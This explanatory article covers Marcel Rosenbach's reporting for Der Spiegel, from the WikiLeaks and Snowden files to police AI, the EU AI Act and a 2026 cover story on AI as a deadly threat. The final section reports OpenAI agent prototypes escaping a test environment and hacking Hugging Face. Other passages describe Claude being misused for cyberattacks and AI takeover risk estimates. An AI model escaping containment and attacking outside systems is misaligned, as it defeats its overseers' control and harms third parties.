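# Marcel Rosenbach's reporting on artificial intelligence in Der Spiegel

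## Marcel Rosenbach and his reporting on WikiLeaks and the NSA

Marcel Rosenbach (born 1972 in Koblenz) is a German journalist who has worked since 2001 for *Der Spiegel*, a weekly news magazine in Hamburg. He became known for investigations based on two very large leaks of American government documents: the military and diplomatic files that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011, and the files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), took in 2013. He has since also written about artificial intelligence, including articles on police software and AI companies. A February 2026 cover story he wrote with Simon Book and René Pfister compared AI with the atomic bomb.

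Most of what is now called AI is machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is machine learning that produces text, images or code on request. Rosenbach's best-known earlier work was about mass surveillance, in which a state collects data on whole populations and searches it afterwards, whereas older intelligence work began with a named suspect.

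According to the European Press Prize's biography *Marcel Rosenbach*, he studied political science and journalism at the University of Hamburg and trained at the Henri Nannen School of Journalism. He joined *Der Spiegel* after working as an editor at the *Berliner Zeitung*, and has mostly covered business and national security there. His interest in intelligence services predates both the WikiLeaks and NSA leaks. In *Der NSA-Komplex*, Rosenbach and Holger Stark (2014) recall going to lectures in Hamburg in the early 1990s by Philip Agee, who had left the CIA and become an early whistleblower. Stark, then a colleague at *Der Spiegel*, co-wrote both books with Rosenbach.

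*Der Spiegel* sells about 700,000 copies a week and owes its standing to exposés of government misconduct. In 1962, police raided its offices and arrested its founder, Rudolf Augstein, after it published an article on the West German army's poor readiness. The treason case collapsed, and the defence minister was forced out. By 2010 the magazine employed the equivalent of 80 full-time fact checkers, but its reporter Claas Relotius still invented people and quotations in at least 14 stories. The fraud came out in 2018 because a co-author, Juan Moreno, grew suspicious and gathered evidence.

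### The WikiLeaks releases

WikiLeaks, which Julian Assange founded in 2006, publishes documents that insiders pass to it. In July 2010, *Der Spiegel*, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* published their first articles on 91,731 US military documents about the war in Afghanistan. Rosenbach was one of six authors who worked on them at *Der Spiegel*. Nearly 400,000 reports from Iraq followed that autumn. *Der Spiegel*'s *The WikiLeaks Iraq Logs* (2010) opened with one day from those reports, when grenades, snipers and roadside bombs killed 231 people.

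The third release, in November 2010, consisted of 243,270 cables from American embassies and 8,017 directives that the State Department had sent them. Der Spiegel's *A Superpower's View of the World* (2010) described how more than 50 reporters and researchers went through the material. The magazine withheld the names of most informants, making exceptions for people who ranked high enough to matter politically. It accepted some of the US government's security objections and rejected others where it thought the public interest was more important.

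Rosenbach and Stark wrote an article with Friedmann, Goetz and one other colleague on what the cables revealed about Germany. *How America Views the Germans* reported that American diplomats considered Chancellor Angela Merkel "risk averse" and her foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, a "wild card". It also reported that an informant had given the Americans internal papers from the German coalition talks of October 2009. Rosenbach later told the German broadcaster DW that the magazine saw the cables as the climax of that year's releases.

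The first book, Rosenbach and Stark's *Staatsfeind WikiLeaks* ("State Enemy WikiLeaks", 2011), describes how, in the words of its subtitle, a group of internet activists challenged the most powerful nations in the world. It argues that WikiLeaks and journalism changed each other. The 2010 releases fit this well, since WikiLeaks supplied raw documents in bulk and the newsrooms checked them, selected what to publish and withheld names. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, found the book perceptive and its authors "neither fans nor opponents" of the platform. His praise carries some weight because the first thing he noticed in the book was Assange dismissing him as too close to power.

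### How the Snowden files reached Der Spiegel

In mid-June 2013, on the way home from a journalists' conference, Rosenbach and Stark learned by phone that Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists to whom Snowden had given his archive in Hong Kong, was willing to meet them. They flew to Rio de Janeiro the next morning with hard disks, laptops and encryption software. Greenwald pointed them to documents about Germany but asked them to obtain the files some other way, and they returned to Berlin without them. They then approached the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras, who had also been in Hong Kong, and proposed that she work with them as a co-author and freelancer. She therefore shares the byline on the articles that followed.

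The first of these, *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe* by Poitras, Rosenbach and colleagues, appeared within weeks and reported that the NSA was saving data from around half a billion communications a month. The American digital-rights group EFF (2013) quoted *Der Spiegel*'s finding that the agency stored a large share of Germany's telephone and internet connection data, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

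Every Friday at deadline, the reporters argued over details with the NSA by email or conference call. On one call, the agency's spokeswoman said that a larger number of government employees were listening but declined to identify them. Rosenbach and Stark write that they left out sensitive information at several points because journalism should not do the work of hostile states or rival services.

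### "Codename Apalachee"

In late August 2013 the magazine published the investigation for which the European Press Prize shortlisted Rosenbach. It set out to test a promise. On 9 August President Barack Obama had said that the NSA had no interest in anything but preventing terrorist attacks. Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark (2013), in *Codename ‘Apalachee’*, answered with the agency's own papers, chiefly these:

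- Floor plans of the European Union's new mission to the United Nations in New York, with enlarged copies of the areas that held the data servers. "Apalachee" was the NSA's name for this office.
- A secret overview from September 2010 of operations against that mission and against the EU embassy in Washington, codenamed "Magothy".
- A status report from June 2012 on new access to the UN's internal communications.
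- A 12-page chart from April 2013 that ranked what the United States wanted to know about each country or organisation, from 1 (most wanted) to 5 (least).
- A 29-page State Department directive of July 2009 that told diplomats to gather UN officials' phone numbers, passwords, credit card numbers and biometric data. *Der Spiegel* had already reported on this one in 2010.

The September 2010 overview lists bugs in both EU offices, copies of the hard disks in New York and a tap on the internal computer network in Washington. The two offices shared a virtual private network, an encrypted link that joins separate sites into one network. So if a software update or an alert administrator shut NSA technicians out of one office's systems, they regained access through the other's. They noted in an internal presentation that they had done this several times.

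NSA technicians broke the encryption of the UN's video conferencing system, and in just under three weeks the number of decrypted communications rose from 12 to 458. In 2011 the agency also caught Chinese intelligence spying on the UN and tapped what the Chinese were collecting. The NSA and CIA jointly ran listening posts in 80 American embassies and consulates, with antennas hidden in structures such as rooftop maintenance sheds.

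Poitras and colleagues reported less about what happened to the data afterwards. One programme, "Blarney", worked with at least one American telecommunications company and yielded about 11,000 pieces of information a year, some of which reached the president's daily briefing. Before a UN vote connected with the Iraq war, intercepts reportedly let the NSA tell American diplomats that they had their majority. The article does not describe how analysts stored or searched the intercepts, or mention automated analysis. It is also not about mass surveillance in the strict sense, because the targets were particular institutions. Poitras and colleagues class Blarney as traditional espionage against foreign governments.

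The article holds up as a refutation of Obama's promise. Preventing a bombing would not be a reason to bug a trade delegation, and the White House spokeswoman did not deny the spying. She said that the United States gathers intelligence abroad "just like any other nation". Some of the article's other claims are weaker. Its figures come from NSA reports in which staff described their successes to colleagues. The April 2013 chart gives EU trade and foreign policy only a 3, and energy security and technology a 5, so Europe was a target but not a pressing one. The article also first states that the NSA papers "correspond to" the State Department directive, then a few lines later that the directive served as the basis for secret operations. It quotes no document that establishes the second claim.

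Some of the consequences had begun before the article appeared, because *Der Spiegel* had first reported on the bugging of EU offices in June, in a report that Statewatch summarises in *EU-USA data surveillance*. By August the EU had opened an investigation, its technicians were searching for bugs, and its New York mission had new security doors. The French foreign minister had called the spying unacceptable, and members of the European Parliament were threatening to suspend talks on a trade agreement. *U.N. Will Talk To U.S. About Spying Claims* (2013), from the Kansas radio station KMUW, reports that after "Apalachee" a UN spokesman said the organisation would raise the matter with the American authorities and pointed to the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects diplomatic missions.

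In October the magazine revealed that the NSA had monitored Merkel for years. That story had the larger effect in Germany and won its ten authors the Henri Nannen Prize for investigative reporting. Bertelsmann's *Curtain Up for the Best Journalists* (2014) lists Rosenbach, Stark and Poitras among them, along with René Pfister, later a co-author of the 2026 cover story. "Apalachee" won nothing. The European Press Prize's *Shortlist 2014* (2014) lists it among the investigative nominees, behind a Reuters series on the wealth of Iran's supreme leader. Another nominee was Simon Book, then with *Handelsblatt* and later the third author of the 2026 story. Rosenbach and Stark were also named "Journalists of the Year". *Die Jury der „Journalisten des Jahres“ 2016* (2016) lists them as the 2013 winners, while the European Press Prize biography gives the year as 2014.

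### The argument of "Der NSA-Komplex"

The second book, from spring 2014, makes the argument about mass surveillance that "Apalachee" does not make. It starts from the legal principle that, under the rule of law, the authorities may watch a person only once they have grounds for suspicion. Rosenbach and Stark contend that this principle has largely lost its force since the 11 September 2001 attacks. The NSA and its British partner, GCHQ, record as much as they can because anyone might later turn out to be a suspect.

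Their most telling evidence, from the Snowden papers, is that analysts no longer have to enter their targets by hand. Instead, analysts use exclusion databases to list the numbers, email endings or companies the system should skip. The system collects automatically by default unless an analyst decides to exclude someone. The authors do not describe this as machine learning.

Rosenbach and Stark's main example is GCHQ's programme "Tempora", which taps fibre-optic cables and keeps everything it draws from them for about three days, long enough for analysts in both agencies to go through it. In 2012 it collected 40 billion items a day. Rosenbach and Stark maintain that the three-day limit existed only because the disks were full, and that the agencies were building larger data centres for that reason. They conclude more generally that technical feasibility has been the main criterion for the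 great powers' intelligence services in recent years, and that the services did whatever became possible.

This is slightly overstated, because an exclusion list is still a rule about whom not to watch, even if it puts the burden on the wrong side. But it is hard to read the cited documents as anything but support for the narrower claim that the agencies collected data first and looked for reasons later.

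Werner Koep-Kerstin asked why the US government ran the surveillance programmes in *Der Weg in die totale Überwachung* (2014), his favourable review of Rosenbach and Stark's book for the Humanistische Union, a German civil-rights organisation. He noted that the government had at first credited the programmes with preventing 54 terrorist attacks, but only four of those cases were substantiated. He found Rosenbach and Stark's answer in their last chapter, where they argue that the aim is global dominance in information, which makes the affair a geopolitical dispute over the future of the internet. They do credit the NSA with some success against terrorism, mentioning in passing that its tips exposed the Sauerland group, which had been planning attacks in Germany.

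The sharpest criticism appeared in *Der Spiegel* itself. Maassen (2014), in *NSA Book Review*, wrote that the book put scattered revelations into context but contained little that was new. He also criticised its gushing tone towards Snowden and its exaggerated fears of agencies using "Big Data" analysis to know people's thoughts before they think them. He has a point about the tone. The introduction likens Snowden's generation to the rebels of 1968 and Snowden himself to a sober human-rights lawyer. But Hans-Georg Maassen was not a neutral reader. He ran Germany's domestic intelligence service, and the book opens with him at breakfast with the head of the NSA, which it compares to the boss of Volkswagen sitting down with a local dealer.

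### Reading a shared byline

All of these articles and books have more than one author, and the bylines do not show who wrote which passage, so it is hard to say what Rosenbach himself thinks. The main article on the embassy cables appeared under "SPIEGEL Staff" and cannot count as evidence of any one person's opinion.

A report has a slant, and the Afghan documents are a good test of how to find it because three newsrooms worked from the same files. Joel Meares compared the results in the Columbia Journalism Review. The *New York Times* concentrated on Pakistan's secret help for the Taliban and on gaps between the files and official statements. The *Guardian* led with civilians whom coalition troops had killed. Rosenbach and his five colleagues gave much of their space to the growing danger for German soldiers around Kunduz and wrote that the German army had "stumbled into the conflict with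 great naivety". Each newsroom chose its subject partly for its readers at home, so a single choice of subject is weak evidence of what a writer believes, and a subject the writer returns to for years is better evidence.

The framing of "Apalachee" is more revealing. The phrase "frighteningly ambitious" is the authors' own, as is the judgment that Obama's assurance was untrue if the NSA's internal documents are to be believed. All three put their names to both. "Absolutely unacceptable" is a quotation from the French foreign minister and shows only that they thought it worth printing. The selection of quotations also matters, with several from angry European politicians and the White House's reply near the end.

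How much an article reveals of a journalist's own opinion also depends on its type. In an interview, the answers give the interviewee's opinions, and the journalist's show only in the questions, if at all. A signed commentary gives only its author's opinion, which is how *Der Spiegel* could print Maassen's attack on a book by two of its own reporters. In their books, Rosenbach and Stark argue openly, but as "we". Because Stark co-wrote both books and most of the NSA articles, it is hard to tell the two men's opinions apart in the work of those years. It is safer to attribute an argument to Rosenbach when he repeats it with different co-authors.

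## Articles on surveillance technology, AI companies and European rules

The 2026 cover story is the only article on AI in *Der Spiegel* that is certain to be Rosenbach's. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG credits it to Book, Pfister and Rosenbach in *Forget the killing machine*. No byline of his is confirmed on police software, ChatGPT, OpenAI or any other AI company, or on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. He may well have written about some of these, since much of the magazine's archive is behind a paywall, but that likelihood is not evidence of his views on them.

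His name appears on an investigation of phone tracking from the autumn before the cover story. It isn't about AI, but it shows what kind of surveillance he was reporting on by then. The German disputes over police software and face searches, and the European law that applies to them, are the background to anything he later wrote about AI and the state.

### The First Wap investigation

First Wap, a company in Jakarta, sells software for locating mobile phones. The European Press Prize's *The Surveillance secrets team* lists Rosenbach and Christo Buschek as the *Der Spiegel* reporters on the October 2025 investigation into the company. They worked with Lighthouse Reports in the Netherlands, paper trail media in Germany, *Der Standard* in Austria, *Haaretz* in Israel and several other newsrooms.

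The software relies on SS7, an old signalling system that phone companies use to route calls and text messages to each other's customers. A network has to keep a record of roughly where a phone is to reach it. Anyone who can send queries through the system can therefore request the location of a phone in another country without installing anything on it. This requires access to the phone network but no machine learning.

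The reporters had a dataset of phone numbers that First Wap's software had tracked. According to the story on the European Press Prize site, they matched around 1,500 of the numbers to their users and spoke to more than 100 of those people. International investigative journalists were among the targets. The team also reported that in private, First Wap executives boasted that they could hack WhatsApp accounts and laughed about evading sanctions.

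Surveillance companies have long maintained that they sell only to government agencies, for fighting serious crime, and that misuse is rare. The team's summary asserts that the investigation "definitively dismantles that narrative". The story more carefully calls the list of targets a sign of massive abuse, and the evidence supports this wording better. It is hard to see how tracking investigative journalists helps to fight serious crime. The story also cites earlier cases in which investigators found spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group on the phones of journalists and government critics, and spyware from another Israeli firm, Paragon, on those of Italian journalists. But the 1,500 people are not a random sample of everyone First Wap's customers tracked, because reporters can more easily identify someone with a public profile and have more reason to try. The data can therefore show that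 abuse happened on a considerable scale, but not what share of the tracking was abusive.

Much as in Rosenbach's earlier work, several newsrooms shared the checking of a large body of internal data. The main difference from the Snowden files is that a private company supplied the surveillance. Each search also began with a particular phone number, so this was not mass surveillance in the strict sense, no matter how many numbers the customers entered.

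### Palantir and police data analysis

The German debate about AI in policing has largely been about Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir. Gotham combines records that police forces keep in many separate systems, so an officer can search them all together and get an answer within seconds, as DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025) describes.

Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria have authorised their police to carry out "automated data analysis", and Berlin and Baden-Württemberg have since followed, according to *#rp26 speaker Constanze Kurz & Franziska Görlitz*, re:publica's announcement of a talk at its Berlin conference on digital society. The announcement is openly hostile in tone towards Palantir and its owners. It attributes the use of Palantir's Gotham program only to "several" states, since a state can authorise this kind of analysis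 without buying the program.

Both DW and re:publica describe the software as AI, but much of what it does is AI only in a loose sense. Linking a car registration to an address and a witness statement requires no learning from data. Machine learning is involved if the software estimates who is likely to commit an offence. Critics cited by DW warn that Gotham "enables" such predictive policing, which is a weaker claim than saying German police already practise it.

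The *Der Spiegel* cover story "Leben nach Zahlen" ("Living by the Numbers") raised the question of whether people want algorithms to predict how a child will do at school, or whether someone risks becoming a criminal or developing cancer. The passage, which the design consultancy Experientia quotes in *Big Data knows what your future holds*, has no byline, so it is evidence of the magazine's concerns but not of Rosenbach's.

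The strongest legal objection to Gotham is that a search across all police files can draw victims, witnesses and people who once reported a stolen bicycle into an investigation. This objection applies even if the software uses no prediction or AI. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws on automated analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional, because they let the police run such searches without a sufficiently concrete danger to justify them. States can still authorise the technique under stricter conditions. The court's reasoning is close to the principle of suspicion before surveillance that Rosenbach and Stark defended in *Der NSA-Komplex*.

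The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde objects to Palantir itself, accusing the company of pursuing a form of technofascism. According to a DW article on German intelligence agencies turning Palantir down, he bases this on *The Technological Republic*, a book by the company's chief executive, Alex Karp. Mudde reads it as a manifesto for a world controlled by surveillance companies under the leadership of an authoritarian United States, and he wants Europe to end all cooperation. Palantir's side replied that Germany needed the company's expertise and that the German debate about such software sounded like talk of witchcraft.

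These objections call for different remedies. Using a European supplier would resolve much of Mudde's objection, but it would not help a witness whose name comes up in a search. Palantir's reply does not address the constitutional objection, even if the company is right about the expertise.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is a form of machine learning. The software learns from many photographs how to turn a face into a series of numbers, which it then compares with those of other faces. Police can use it on people as they walk past a camera, or later to identify someone in a picture.

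Saxony's police have had a system called PerIS since 2019/20. At the end of 2023 the state's interior minister, Armin Schuster, said he knew of no comparably powerful system, at least in Europe. heise online's *Saxony and Berlin* reports on the use of live facial recognition, apparently based on PerIS, in two investigations. One concerned vehicles being moved across borders, and the other an aggravated robbery at a petrol station, which the police linked to a gang that steals from safes. Both crimes are serious, but much less so than the terrorist attacks usually cited to justify live facial recognition.

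The federal government also wants to let police compare a suspect's face with pictures on the internet. Companies such as PimEyes and Clearview AI already collect publicly available photographs on a large scale. A first proposal failed in 2024, partly because of resistance in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. The government tried again in September 2025, this time with a reform of the code of criminal procedure. The plan still needed the approval of both chambers when Biometric Update published *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images* in June 2026.

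The obstacle is the AI Act, which bans, without exceptions, building face databases through untargeted scraping (the automatic copying of pictures from the internet). Whether the plan breaks this ban depends on whether police can make such a comparison without a database. The information scientist Dirk Lewandowski (2025) examined this technical question for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?* ("Do the police need a database for biometric matching?"). He concluded that national plans for matching faces against internet pictures would conflict with EU law.

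To find one face among billions of pictures, a program needs numerical descriptions of them prepared in advance for comparison, because downloading and measuring every picture for each search would take far too long.

A research paper from the Bundestag (2025) breaks the ban into three parts: someone must create or expand a face database, do so by untargeted scraping, and use an AI system for it. A government defending its plan could dispute any of these, for example by arguing that a search for one suspect is targeted. That argument seems logically weak to me. Even if the search is targeted, the collection can't be, because nobody knows in advance which pictures show the suspect and the database therefore has to include everyone else as well.

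### What the AI Act covers

The face-database ban belongs to the strictest part of the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose:

- **Prohibited uses** include scraping for face databases and predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits.
- **High-risk uses** include many in policing, border control, hiring and education. They are legal, but providers must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible.
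- **Uses with transparency duties** include chatbots, whose users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters, faces almost no new duties.

The Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to avert a terrorist attack or a threat to life, and to locate suspects in a list of serious crimes. They generally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The list includes organised or armed robbery, so a case like the one at the petrol station might qualify, but it does not include moving stolen cars across borders. The Act classifies identifying someone afterwards from recorded footage as a high-risk use and permits it under conditions.

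The European Parliament at first called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but the member states did not agree. In *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* ("For public spaces without automated biometric recognition systems"), a Bundestag motion from the left-wing party Die Linke, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues object that the AI Act still lacks a clear ban on remote biometric identification. They warn that the gaps prepare the ground for more mass surveillance in public spaces. The exceptions support this warning to some extent, because a city must install the cameras and software before it can run even one permitted search, and a later government then only has to widen the list of exceptions.

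Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, because their makers cannot know every use in advance. Developers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing.

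None of this applies to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the same facial recognition software can be subject to the Act in a police station and exempt in an intelligence service. The Act would therefore not cover much of what Rosenbach reported from the Snowden files, even if a European agency did it with machine learning, or the autonomous weapons in the 2026 cover story.

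## The 2026 cover story on AI as a deadly threat

"Die Todesmaschine" ("The Death Machine"), by Book, Pfister and Rosenbach, was the cover story of *Der Spiegel* 10/2026, published at the end of February. The cover read "Tödliche Intelligenz" ("Deadly Intelligence"), and an English version followed in March as "Reckless, Suicidal Race". The three writers argue that AI is as dangerous as the invention of the atomic bomb and that people must rein it in while they can.

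Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn of the Berlin institute HIIG published a detailed reply in March. Kettemann is a law professor who heads research on new technologies there, and Efferenn runs the institute's science communication. The article's examples and figures below come from their summary.

### From a horror film to a call for regulation

The article opens with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In the film, an executive on stage presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. Swarms of these drones later murder politicians and students, and nobody can establish who sent them. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists in parts. The drones are frightening because they are cheap and always do what their owners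 want.

According to Kettemann and Efferenn, the article then compares AI to the atomic bomb, on the grounds that AI could change the logic of war and deterrence and that this could set off a global arms race. The comparison was common that spring. A *New York Times* report from April, reposted as *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), also likened the contest between China, the United States and Russia over AI weapons to the dawn of the nuclear age.

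The nuclear comparison works well for the arms race but much less well for limiting the spread of AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count at a limited number of plants, whereas anyone who obtains software can copy it. The comparison is also a poor model for the article's other fear, that machines will slip out of human control, because a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it.

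The article's first example is the misuse of Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, for cyberattacks. In the best-known case by then, which Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, but people chose the victims and approved the main steps.

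The next example is AI-guided drones in Ukraine, which are often less independent than the phrase suggests. Typically a pilot flies the drone towards the front and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then follows the vehicle from one video frame to the next and steers the last stretch, where Russian jamming tends to cut the radio link. Manufacturers know that this could lead to weapons that need no pilot. A call for restraint seems to offer little to Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy. In a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted as *AI in warfare* (2026), he said the choice was between robots killing his people in 50 years and the Russians doing it in one.

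The article's autonomous combat jets were further from use. One example is the X-BAT from the American start-up Shield AI. Armor Harris, an executive at the company, boasted that it could "close its own kill chains", meaning find, track and attack a target, without outside help. Responsible Statecraft's *Defense startup announces world’s ‘first autonomous fighter jet’* noted that the plane was still untested. Harris's phrase does not make clear whether a person would have to approve the shot. The last example is Chinese robots, which Kettemann and Efferenn mention but do not describe.

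The article then turns to AI pioneers who fear for humanity's survival, and it ends with a warning of an apocalypse. Russell had already said earlier in February that the race between technology companies could risk human extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. The Spiegel article calls for regulation, which is described in its web address as urgently necessary to avoid deadly risks.

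Part of the industry moved partway towards this position within months. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). They asked for less than *Der Spiegel* did, because building the tools would not commit anyone to using them. But their signatures make it harder to dismiss the article's demand as alarmism from outside the industry.

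### What Amodei and Hinton meant by their numbers

According to Kettemann and Efferenn, the article quotes Amodei on a "25 per cent probability" that AI will destroy humanity, and gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's figure as "10 to 20 per cent". They object that the article puts neither number into context.

Amodei's own statements were vaguer. At a conference held by the news site Axios in September 2025, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, without naming a period or equating "badly" with extinction. In a 2023 podcast he had given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether through misuse by people and states or failures of the AI itself. That would include a war or a lasting dictatorship, which many people could survive, so "destroy humanity" describes only the worst of the outcomes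 he had in mind. But the critics put only the number in quotation marks in their summary, so the simplification may be theirs and not *Der Spiegel*'s.

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has given a range of 10 to 20 per cent for two outcomes. He gave it in December 2024 when a BBC radio interviewer asked him about the chance of an AI apocalypse, and newspapers reported it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. In a CBS interview the following April, he gave the same range as the chance that AI systems take over. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reported his warning that month as one about AI taking control of humans, whereas *Artificially incautious* (2026) applies the figure to extinction. Both outcomes are existential risks in the usual sense, which includes a permanent loss of control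 over humanity's future, but they are very different predictions because people can lose control and stay alive.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave a more precise estimate in September 2026, putting the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton's estimate was similar but covered 30 years, so Hubinger's is a much stronger claim.

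Kettemann and Efferenn add that there is no scientific way to assess such figures. They are right that nobody can calculate them from past cases, as an insurer would. But the figures can still be good evidence about the people who give them. Whether or not the estimate is sound, it is newsworthy that a chief executive sees a one-in-four chance of disaster and builds the technology anyway.

Some people suspect that such warnings are advertising. According to Axios, many read Hubinger's post, published weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, as either a communications blunder or fear marketing. Advertising can't explain the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. It also doesn't easily explain the one from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers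 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The cover story was right to take the pioneers seriously, but it should have told readers what each number referred to.

### One machine or many

Kettemann and Efferenn accept that the article's examples are real and deserve scrutiny. They object to its framing, which makes language models, drones and jets all look like early versions of a single machine that will one day surpass its makers. They find the same idea in the AI-generated cover picture, which shows a robot's head that is half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red. They write that something must look like an agent to be feared like one.

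The cover story's examples involve different technologies. Software that follows a tank through a video image can't write a computer virus, and improving it does not bring superintelligence closer. It is still fair to discuss the examples together, because general-purpose models do blur the boundaries. The same Claude that helps a company write its software can help a hacker break into it, and governments that fear falling behind will want every kind of military AI at once.

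The remedies differ as well. A treaty could restrict drones that choose their own targets, while stopping hackers from misusing Claude depends largely on Anthropic's own controls. Neither would help much against a future system that nobody can control, which might require limits on what companies may build. The critics are largely right on this point, because readers can't tell from "rein in the machines" which of these remedies to ask for.

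They are less convincing when they object that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task, does not exist and may never. The article warns about the future, and disagreement over whether a danger will arrive is no reason to ignore it. Their own counterexamples range from credit models to music recommendations and are at least as mixed as the ones they criticise.

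### The missing UN talks

Kettemann and Efferenn say the article never uses the term "autonomous weapon system", although diplomats have negotiated under that name for years. This is a strange omission in an article about killer drones and combat jets. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without a human decision in each case. By this definition, the drones in *Slaughterbots* are autonomous weapons, but a Ukrainian drone whose pilot has marked the target is not one. The term would therefore have helped *Der Spiegel*'s readers classify the examples.

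Since 2014, states have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. The talks had produced no treaty when the cover story appeared.

Supporters of a ban or limits have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2025 it adopted a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, with 156 states in favour by Kettemann and Efferenn's count. The United States and Russia, which both build such systems, were among the few that voted against. The expert group in Geneva was due to report in November 2026 to the convention's review conference, which decides by consensus.

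The UN and the Red Cross have pressed for international rules on autonomous weapons, according to an Associated Press report on PBS News. Since 2021, the Red Cross has wanted to prohibit those that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. Kettemann and Efferenn overstate this position when they say that the Red Cross has clearly rejected autonomous weapons.

The article mentions the December vote, as its critics concede, but doesn't explain the talks behind it. This omission seriously weakens an article that demands regulation, even if one can reasonably argue that a magazine story is not a survey of diplomacy and that more than ten years of talks without a treaty support its sense of urgency. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so the UN talks are the obvious place to seek the rules the article calls for.

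Kettemann and Efferenn also argue that the reality of current wars is more sobering than the image of a killing machine. They write that armies use AI mainly to analyse intelligence, plan operations and speed up decisions. This is less reassuring than they seem to think. If software proposes targets faster than officers can check them, human approval of each strike may mean very little.

### Everyday harms

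Kettemann and Efferenn also object that the image of AI as a doomsday machine hides harms that are already well documented. They point to software that draws up shift rosters by criteria the workers never see, and to systems that learn from past decisions and repeat the prejudice in them. They add that even developers cannot fully explain some of these systems.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic makes a similar case from the political left. He argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. This is a sharper criticism than saying the Spiegel article left something out, because it means that frightening stories about all-powerful machines could help to sell unreliable ones.

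An article about war and extinction need not also cover credit scoring. The objection succeeds only if stories about catastrophe draw attention away from everyday harms, and the critics offer no evidence that they do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found some evidence that they don't. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The objection is therefore weak as a charge against this one article, though it may still hold for editors and governments, because a survey can't show what they do with their limited time.

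In a 2023 case about Schufa, the German credit agency, the European Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This is also a problem for the critics' favourite everyday example, a bank's model that estimates whether a customer will repay a loan. The critics call the estimate only a basis for a decision because a credit officer then examines it.

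### Do machines act?

The underlying disagreement is about agency. Kettemann and Efferenn hold that AI systems have no intentions or interests, and that the systems' apparent intelligence comes from human data, decisions and goals. "Machines do not simply act. They are deployed," they write. In their view, calling AI a killing machine therefore obscures the people behind it.

Events in July 2026, which neither side could have known about in the spring, put this to the test. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its agents could hack. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by choosing the steps themselves. taz's *KI von OpenAI unternimmt selbstständig Hackerangriff* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's own account, that prototypes had broken out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

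It is difficult to describe this as mere deployment, because OpenAI deployed the agents to take a test and they attacked another company. Whether the agents had intentions in the human sense is a philosophical question, and Hugging Face would have had the same problem either way. If "machines do not act" means that AI systems do only what people send them to do, the break-in shows that the claim is false.

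The claim about responsibility still holds, because people at OpenAI set the agents a hacking task and built the test environment that failed to contain them. Kettemann and Efferenn also write that the best automated systems recognise when they should stop and consult a person. This is a useful standard, and OpenAI's agents failed it badly.

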